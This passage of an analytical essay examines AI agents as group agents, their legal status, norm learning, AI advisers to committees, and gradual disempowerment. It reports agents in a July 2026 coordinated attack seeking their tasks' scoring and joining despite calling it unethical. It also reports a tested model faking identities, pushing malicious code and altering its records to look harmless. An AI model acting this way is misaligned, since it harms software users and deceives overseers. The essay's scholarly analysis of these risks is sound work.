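Under List's conditions for agency, the board's most important lack was a procedure for settling which decisions were its own. Its agents pooled information and acted, and some of the teams clearly acted jointly. But if two coordinators had given contradictory orders, nothing would have settled which order was the board's. Silence sometimes counted as consent, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, while another took its waiting time from an earlier case. The veto on the email worked because the agent that had asked chose to accept it.

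A collective goal is harder to rule out. On the morning of 11 July, hundreds of agents dropped other projects within hours because someone had reported progress against Hugging Face. This looks like the flexible pursuit of a purpose, but agents with the same problem may rush towards the same possible solution without having a goal in common, like the people in Searle's park who run to the same shelter. METR analysed 100 agents that joined at the peak and found that 97 wanted to learn how their own tasks would be scored, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group (an agent could have several reasons).

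The volunteers are better evidence of a shared goal, since they took risks for others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and some of the volunteers believed they had already failed, so they may have had little to lose. But they could have refused, and volunteering offered them little. Many agents evidently acted to benefit others. This is a trait of the individual agents, however, and the board itself had a goal only if something made their efforts serve one purpose when circumstances changed.

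Early on 12 July many agents stopped running at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply. On the 13th a different agent was coordinating, and many of the remaining agents had returned to an earlier project. An organisation with formal positions would have had a rule about who took over, but any group would slow down if most of its members vanished overnight, so the episode is weak evidence either way.

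Jørgensen and colleagues' test of collective agency suggests a better experiment. Researchers could run the agents again and tell some of them that their own tasks had already passed. If the board had a goal of its own, those agents should keep working towards it for as long as the others needed them. If each agent was trying to pass its own task and sometimes helping others, most should gradually stop. Nobody seems to have tried this, and OpenAI has deactivated the model that most of the agents ran on.

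### Copies of one model

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of that single model. They had the same training and similar tasks, so they would often have behaved alike even without communicating. This helps explain why agents had already started a different board five hours before the main one, and why at least two of them invented mailboxes separately. METR noticed that agents could understand very cryptic messages, possibly because the writer and the reader were the same model in a similar position. An OpenAI researcher said that agents had been trained to work with other agents in some settings, so their readiness to accept assignments may have come from training.

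This explanation is consistent with agents taking different roles. Gintis's drivers all follow one rule, but half stop and half go because they see different lights. Similarly, the same model could coordinate when it had a large budget and volunteer for a dangerous experiment when it had almost none.

But being copies isn't enough to produce a convention. Two new copies of Llama 3.1 that must choose between Q and M match only half the time, as expected by chance. They agree later because each responds to its past meetings. Agents that aren't copies can also develop a convention. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports naming games that mixed models from seven families, in which the populations still moved towards one name, the stronger model's choice. The proposed reason is that language models tend to repeat whatever is most common in their memory, and this tendency is stronger in larger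 models.

The copies' similarity probably explains why so many agents were willing to cooperate, while their messages explain which conventions they ended up with. Neither explanation requires the board to have been an agent, but the similarity doesn't rule that out, since the members of a group agent can agree about everything.

### Automated corporations

AI agents might form a group agent more easily if someone gave them the rules that the July agents lacked. Peter French saw an internal decision structure as the basis of corporate agency, and nothing in such a structure obviously requires the office-holders to be human. One AI agent could keep the accounts and another could sign contracts, and if either stopped running, a replacement could read the records and carry on.

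The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that fully automated firms would have great advantages over human ones, because they could copy their best workers and share what each had learned. Dias's 2026 article describes "Agentic Capital", a paper by the philosopher Kevin Vallier, which considers collectives of AI agents that Vallier calls "lineages". "Umpire agents" would settle disputes between them using predictable rules and evidence that others could check. These umpires resemble the public classifier in Hadfield and Weingast's model of law, and the July board had nothing like them.

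An automated company could still face the discursive dilemma even if its workers were all copies of one model. Three copies that had read different surveys could disagree about silt and dredging just as Ana, Bruno and Clara do. They would need a procedure for reaching consistent judgements, and they would have to follow it even when the result went against their individual conclusions. The naming games don't test whether agents can do this, because agreeing on a letter doesn't commit them to anything else.

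One could also doubt that such a company would be a *group* agent. If a single program assigned every role and overruled any copy that disagreed, the company might be better described as one AI system with many parts. Pettit has a similar worry about a group that hands all its decisions to one ruler. The company would more plausibly be a group agent if the copies had separate tasks and information and could object to one another's decisions.

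The law may be less of an obstacle than expected. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under some American company laws, a person could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement binding it to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its last member. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this arrangement. If courts did, the company could own property and make contracts even if the program met none of List's conditions.

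## How people and AI systems might share norms and decisions

Suppose the irrigation association lets an AI agent run its canal. The agent reads the river gauges, opens and shuts the gates, and orders repairs. In some ways it is like a contractor, which has duties of its own and may end up in court. It is also like a newcomer to the village, who has to learn the unwritten rules. If the committee starts asking it what to do, it becomes part of how the farmers decide.

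### An AI agent in the position of a company

List thinks companies have already given people practice in dealing with powerful agents that aren't human. He suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social rather than electronic. A computer can meet his conditions for being an agent if a company can.

He acknowledges that the two cases differ, because the association's decisions supervene on its members' attitudes, but a program's decisions don't supervene on those of its makers. The makers only cause the program to be as it is, much as parents shape a child who later makes her own choices. AI agents might therefore become more independent of people than companies are.

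One night the agent misjudges a storm, opens the wrong gate and floods a neighbour's onions. On List's account, people are responsible for what an AI system does only to the extent that they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. Perhaps Bruno was watching the screen as he should, the committee had chosen a well-tested product, and the manufacturer had taken every reasonable precaution. If so, nobody did anything wrong, yet the neighbour would have blamed a human gatekeeper for the same decision. This is a responsibility gap like the one in the ferry disaster. List doesn't think manufacturers escape responsibility just because they couldn't predict what their system would do, but he accepts that gaps can remain.

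List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives have accepted full responsibility for them. Either arrangement might have to be backed by assets, guarantees or insurance. He suggests strict liability for systems that don't meet this standard but that people still want to use. The association would then pay for the onions even if nobody was at fault, which would give it a reason to buy the safest system and insure against the remaining risk. He also mentions Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", a recorder like the one on an aircraft, which would help investigators work out why the gate opened.

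The agent itself would be fit to be held responsible only if it could make moral judgements and respond to them. List described two ways to build such a system. Engineers can write moral constraints into the program, which makes the system easier to check in advance, but nobody has managed to write morality down as a complete set of rules. They can instead train the system on many examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgement better but is harder to verify.

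Language models can now discuss whether it is wrong to flood a neighbour's field. This meets only half of List's condition, which also requires the judgement to guide what the system does. Many of the agents in the July 2026 attack wrote that it was unethical but joined in anyway. Testers therefore need to give an AI agent a task it can finish only by doing something it has called wrong, and see what it does.

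List would give AI systems legal rights, such as the right to make contracts, only where this serves people and other beings that matter for their own sake. A 2017 European Parliament report suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" who could be liable for damage. Critics replied that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility. List answers that a company's legal personhood doesn't excuse its directors, so a robot's needn't excuse its makers. This is right in principle, but people use companies with no money to avoid paying debts, and they could use robots in the same way. Requiring assets or insurance would prevent this.

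### Legal status without moral standing

The law could in principle let an individual AI system sign contracts or be liable for damage without assuming it has any inner moral life, though Fourie (2026) classes this as controversial. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* separates moral agency from legal agency, and legal agency from legal personhood. A legal person can have rights and duties, and a legal agent can also change them by its own acts. A baby, for example, can own a house but can't sell it.

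Fourie's leading example is a test by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute of the cyber-security abilities of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model created several fake identities and tried to persuade the human maintainer of some software to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie argues that such conduct, which nobody programmed, is hard to attribute to any particular person.

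Strict liability for whoever ran the model would give a victim somebody to sue without giving the model a legal status. The case for a new status is stronger when nobody can find the owner. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI tool whose owner hides behind corporate secrecy rules on a Caribbean island. If such systems had to register as legal persons, courts could at least penalize the system itself. But an owner who is hiding might not register it, so other people would also have to refuse to deal with unregistered systems.

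Some philosophers reject the parallel because they think only living things can be agents. As Fourie explains, one such account requires a system to maintain its own boundaries, to have conditions it must meet to keep existing, and to regulate how it interacts with its surroundings. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros conclude on this basis that current language models are not agents. A company might come slightly closer to meeting these requirements, since it has to bring in money to survive.

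A narrower objection is that a company can respond to moral reasons only because the people in it can, and an AI system has no such members. List replies that what matters is whether the whole system responds to reasons, however it does so. That seems right, but companies are a weaker precedent for AI systems if their responsiveness comes from their members, because building responsible organisations out of responsible people doesn't show that we can build them out of anything else.

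### Learning a village's rules

Much of what a gatekeeper needs to know isn't in any contract. If the committee tells the agent to share the water fairly, the agent still has to decide whether a widow who missed her turn because of a funeral may open her gate the next day. Economists call contracts incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation or write down what to do in each. People fill the gaps with norms and laws. Norms and laws have gaps too, and when people disagree about what these require, they turn to a court or some other authority.

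Gillian Hadfield, who worked on the model of silly rules, concludes that nobody can load all of a community's norms into an AI agent in advance. The agent needs normative competence, the ability to learn norms from how people react and to predict how they would judge a new case. For example, if the agent waters the church garden before the orchards and the neighbours become curt, it has to notice the change, work out the reason, and water the orchards first.

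She and her co-authors measure this ability by how far an agent falls short of one that already knows the local rules and how people enforce them. Suppose an agent buys spare parts for canals in many towns. The cheapest supplier has ignored a court order to pay its workers, and residents of every town think it wrong to deal with such a firm. Buying from it saves 10, but a boycott costs the association 30. Residents will find out about the purchase and boycott the association in half the towns.

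| What the agent does | Average gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the town, and buys only where nobody will find out | 5 | 0 |
| Pays 1 to investigate, then does the same | 4 | 1 |
| Never buys | 0 | 5 |
| Always buys | −5 | 10 |

By this measure, the most competent newcomer investigates and then breaks the rule wherever it can avoid punishment. So Hadfield and her co-authors add a second measure, normative compliance, which counts how many more punishable acts an agent commits than someone following the community's rules would, whether or not those acts are punished. The agent that never buys does best on this second measure. The distinction follows Adam Smith, who thought a moral person wants to avoid deserving blame as well as being blamed.

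AI agents would also need a way to look up what a community thinks. Hadfield and her co-authors propose Model Specification Institutions for this purpose. Suppose a local official tells a retailer's AI agent not to buy from a man who opposed his re-election. A retailers' association could already have set up a panel, chosen by a public procedure, to write a general rule against giving in to political pressure. The panel would also publish worked examples for training AI agents. An agent that was still unsure could send its question to a human jury, or to a program that predicts the jury's verdict and that people regularly check against real verdicts. This arrangement would serve as the public classifier in Hadfield and Weingast's model of law, and would work fast enough for AI agents to use.

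They also want AI agents to help enforce norms, for instance by refusing to trade with a firm that ignores court orders. If AI agents replaced human buyers and traded with such firms anyway, firms would have less reason to obey the courts. But a thousand copies of one model may all respond to a false rumour by cutting off an innocent firm on the same afternoon, whereas a thousand shopkeepers will react in different ways and some will ask questions. The firm would therefore need a quick way to appeal.

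An agent that learns from sanctions can also learn the wrong thing. In the public goods games that Herrmann and his colleagues ran, students in Athens and Muscat often punished people who gave generously. An AI agent that only adjusted to sanctions there would have learned to give less. An institution could correct this by stating what the community approves of, but only if its members can judge that better than the punishers can.

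Researchers could test an agent's competence and compliance by putting it in simulated villages with unfamiliar rules, some of which nobody enforces. Köster's berry-gathering agents show that simple programs can learn a rule from sanctions, but not that an agent would keep the rule when unobserved. That is harder to test because a capable agent may notice that it is being tested.

### Fitting in without agreeing

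Researchers often describe AI safety as a problem of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people want or value. Leibo and colleagues disagree with this starting point because they don't believe humanity has one set of deep values for a machine to discover. They think people who disagree profoundly live together because they have customs, courts and elections that keep their disagreements from getting out of hand. They conclude that AI systems should behave appropriately in each setting, whatever the people there value. For example, swearing may be appropriate for an assistant to comedy writers but not for one in a kindergarten.

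Bratman's account of shared policies gives this some support. The committee members who gave trees extra weight in a drought did so for different reasons, and an AI agent could apply their policy without deciding which of them was right about trees.

In their theory of appropriateness, Leibo and his co-authors suggest that people decide what to do by asking, in effect, what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what someone like them does here. They then complete the pattern, much as a language model continues a text. People can state some norms as rules, such as a ban on insults, but can only recognise others, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Developers can give an AI system the first kind as written instructions, but they usually have to train it further to follow the second.

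One company would supply a general model, and communities would adapt copies of it. The company would be responsible for basic safety, ethics and legality, and each community for its own manners. A copy could learn from members who praised it, scolded it or abruptly ended a conversation. It could also learn from how members corrected one another and from which posts had got people banned from a forum.

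In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, and a group of users quickly taught it to say offensive things. Leibo and his colleagues think that a system that learns norms from its users should first assess whether the people correcting it are trustworthy, and that developers can delay the use of a newly learned norm until it passes safety tests. A small group might still change the system's norms, since a tiny minority sometimes overturned a convention in the naming games with language models. A community therefore can't assume that its AI system is as hard to sway as its members.

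A community also has to persuade people to teach its AI assistant. Everyone who uses a well-mannered assistant benefits from it, but each member would rather someone else corrected it, which is the same problem the farmers had with canal repairs. Leibo and his co-authors suggest that correcting the assistant might show other members that a person can be trusted, which would give people some reason to do it.

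AI systems can also correct people. A chatbot that refuses a request may already make the user feel told off, and an artificial teacher would have to deal with disruptive children. Leibo and his co-authors would be uneasy if a government ordered every chatbot to scold impolite people, although they accept that some other societies might not mind. They also point out that if AI systems mostly learned from and corrected one another, their norms could drift away from what people want, and people would then need a way to correct the systems.

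The proposal by Leibo and his co-authors still requires some agreement. An extremist forum could tell its copy of the model to deny the Holocaust, and somebody has to decide whether the general model should allow that. They say there is no single answer, and they care more about whether people accept how such decisions are made. But a decision about the general model affects every community that uses it, so people who want different things from it can't resolve their disagreement by separating.

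Fitting in can also be bad, as they admit when they mention that people once considered slavery appropriate. An AI agent that fitted perfectly into the village that burns grain every midsummer would burn grain too, and it might help keep the custom going, because each villager would have one more neighbour who seemed to approve of it.

They also argued in 2024 that the older fear of machines misunderstanding their instructions now looks unrealistic, because language models grasp common sense so well. On this view, an AI system that misbehaves has usually lost track of its role. That doesn't easily explain the July agents, since many of them seem to have known what was appropriate but were influenced more by something else. A theory of how AI systems learn what is appropriate therefore also needs an account of what makes them act on it, which the measure of compliance is meant to capture.

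### A board and its adviser

A group might instead use AI to help it think. Leibo and colleagues describe an experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and others in which people gave their opinions on an issue and a language model wrote a statement meant to express the whole group's view. Members criticised the draft, and the model revised it. In another experiment, researchers trained a program on people's votes about how to share out money in a small economic game. The program found a rule that a majority of new players voted for.

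An AI assistant could also help with the discursive dilemma by reading the minutes before each vote and warning Ana, Bruno and Clara that opposing the dredging would contradict their earlier decision about silt. They would still have to choose which vote to give up. If the assistant recommended one, and they usually followed its advice, it would have the power of someone who sets the agenda.

Suppose each of the three board members is right 80 per cent of the time about whether the canal will silt up, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 51.2 per cent of the time, and exactly two are right another 38.4 per cent. A majority vote is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time, which is better than any member alone. If all three instead copy an AI adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time, the board's vote is also right only 80 per cent of the time.

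A better adviser doesn't help much if everyone copies it. These are the results with one that is right 90 per cent of the time and whose mistakes are independent of theirs:

| How the board uses the adviser | How often the board is right |
|---|---|
| Nobody consults it | 89.6% |
| One member copies it, and the other two think for themselves | 92.8% |
| Two or three members copy it | 90.0% |
| All three decide first, then follow the adviser unless they unanimously disagree with it | 94.4% |

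The board does best when its members form their own opinions before they hear the adviser's. They could write these opinions down and hand them in first. But the gains depend on how independent the opinions are. If Ana, Bruno and Clara had all learned about silt from summaries written by the same model, their votes would add much less than these figures indicate.

A board that copies its adviser also has less of a mind of its own. In French's sense the decision still belongs to the association, because the board voted and Ana signed the order. The contradictions that Pettit worries about would also disappear if the adviser was consistent. But the board's view of the canal would no longer respond to anything that only its members had noticed. If Clara kept her flood records in a drawer because the adviser sounded sure, the three members would in effect be approving the adviser's opinion without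 forming their own.

This does not have to put the adviser in charge. A patient who follows her doctor's advice still decides about her own body if she could change doctors and would notice if the treatment was making her worse. The board could stay in charge in the same way if it checked the adviser's forecasts against the state of the canal each spring and was willing to replace the adviser. Researchers could test how well boards do this by giving real committees an adviser with a few planted errors and seeing whether a member who has contrary evidence speaks up.

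The case is less clear if the AI system has a vote. List expects technology to blur the boundary between agents made of people and agents made of machines. A mixed board could meet Pettit's requirement that human members knowingly play their parts, while the AI member would only have to do its part reliably. Hakli and Mäkelä would still deny that such a group is responsible in its own right. Under List's conditions for agency, the mix of members matters less than whether the board can form a view of the canal, keep to a purpose and change its plans when a survey proves it wrong.

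### When the advisers all agree

People may find it harder to keep an independent opinion when several AI agents disagree with them at once. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five agents. The agents took the participant's side on one issue and the opposite side on the other. The arguments were the same regardless of how many agents presented them.

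People who talked with several agents changed their opinions more than those who talked with one. When the agents disagreed with them, they moved towards the agents' view, and when the agents agreed, their views became more extreme. They also felt more pressure to go along with the majority, and some wrote that they wanted to belong to the group. Younger participants were more easily influenced.

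Five agents had no more influence than three, and people who met five were more likely to reject the arguments and move further away. Solomon Asch found something similar in the 1950s, when he asked people to compare the lengths of lines after others in the room had given an obviously wrong answer. Conformity rose steeply as the number of others went from one to three, but hardly rose after that.

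With about thirty people in each condition, the experiment by Song and colleagues provides little evidence about exactly where the effect levels off. They also measured opinions before and after each conversation, but not weeks later. Still, because the arguments stayed the same, the extra agents gave participants no new reason to change their minds. Agreement among three people who have thought about an issue separately is some evidence that they are right. But three agents may be copies of one model reading from the same script, in which case their agreement is no stronger evidence than one agent's opinion. People seem to respond to these agents partly as they would to people.

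AI can also change opinions without group pressure. In a much larger study published in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with single chatbots. The most persuasive chatbots tended to make the most factual claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A committee might therefore do better to consult only one AI adviser and check its claims than to consult five and count how many agree.

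### When institutions no longer need people

The farmers on the canal clear the silt together every spring. The committee has to listen to them, because the canal will fail if too many stay at home. If machines clear the silt, the committee can ignore the farmers.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. When people are unhappy, they can strike, emigrate or refuse to fight. If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, these threats lose their force, even if nobody plans this and no AI system tries to seize power.

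In their account, people who lose influence in one area find it harder to keep influence in another. Companies that make most of their money from AI could use it to influence politicians, who might then relax the rules that protected workers. Companies and governments would also be under pressure to keep replacing people, since those that held back might lose to those that didn't. People might be unable to stop this even if they saw it happening.

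Sandberg's theory that law and markets help a society think leads him to a similar worry. He argues that if people can extend their thinking into institutions, they can also extend it into software. Law and markets now rely on the choices of free individuals, who know things that no central planner does. Once AI can do that work, producing wealth might no longer require human autonomy. He asks whether people could then benefit from much better coordination and still keep a place for themselves.

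One reply is that people who produce little can still have considerable power. Pensioners in many democracies receive generous support because they vote and because most people think they are owed it. But the workers who pay for today's pensions expect to grow old themselves, while the owners of an AI company don't expect to become unemployed farmers.

Another reply is that people could use AI to defend themselves. A farmer with a good assistant could read the association's accounts, spot a decision that harmed her and draft an objection overnight. This might help a great deal if the assistants reliably served their users, but it doesn't solve the problem of acting together. Even if forty farmers each had an excellent assistant, each might still prefer to leave the fight with the committee to somebody else.

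Countries that live off oil are the closest thing to a historical test, because their governments depend less on taxing their citizens. Many of them are autocracies. Norway found oil in 1969 and has remained a democracy, probably in part because its democratic institutions were already strong. This suggests institutions can keep serving people after one reason for doing so has weakened, especially if people have secured their rights beforehand. But Norway still needs its teachers, nurses and soldiers, so it hasn't faced what Kulveit and his colleagues describe.

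Game theorists would say the farmers were losing a sanction. Norms of fairness might survive without it for a while, since people often follow a norm even when they could profit by breaking it, but the committee would have less to fear if it stopped treating the farmers fairly. The farmers would be in a stronger position if they had written into the association's rules, before the machines arrived, that members can dismiss the committee, that no machine may vote on its membership, and that someone must always know how to work the gates by hand.
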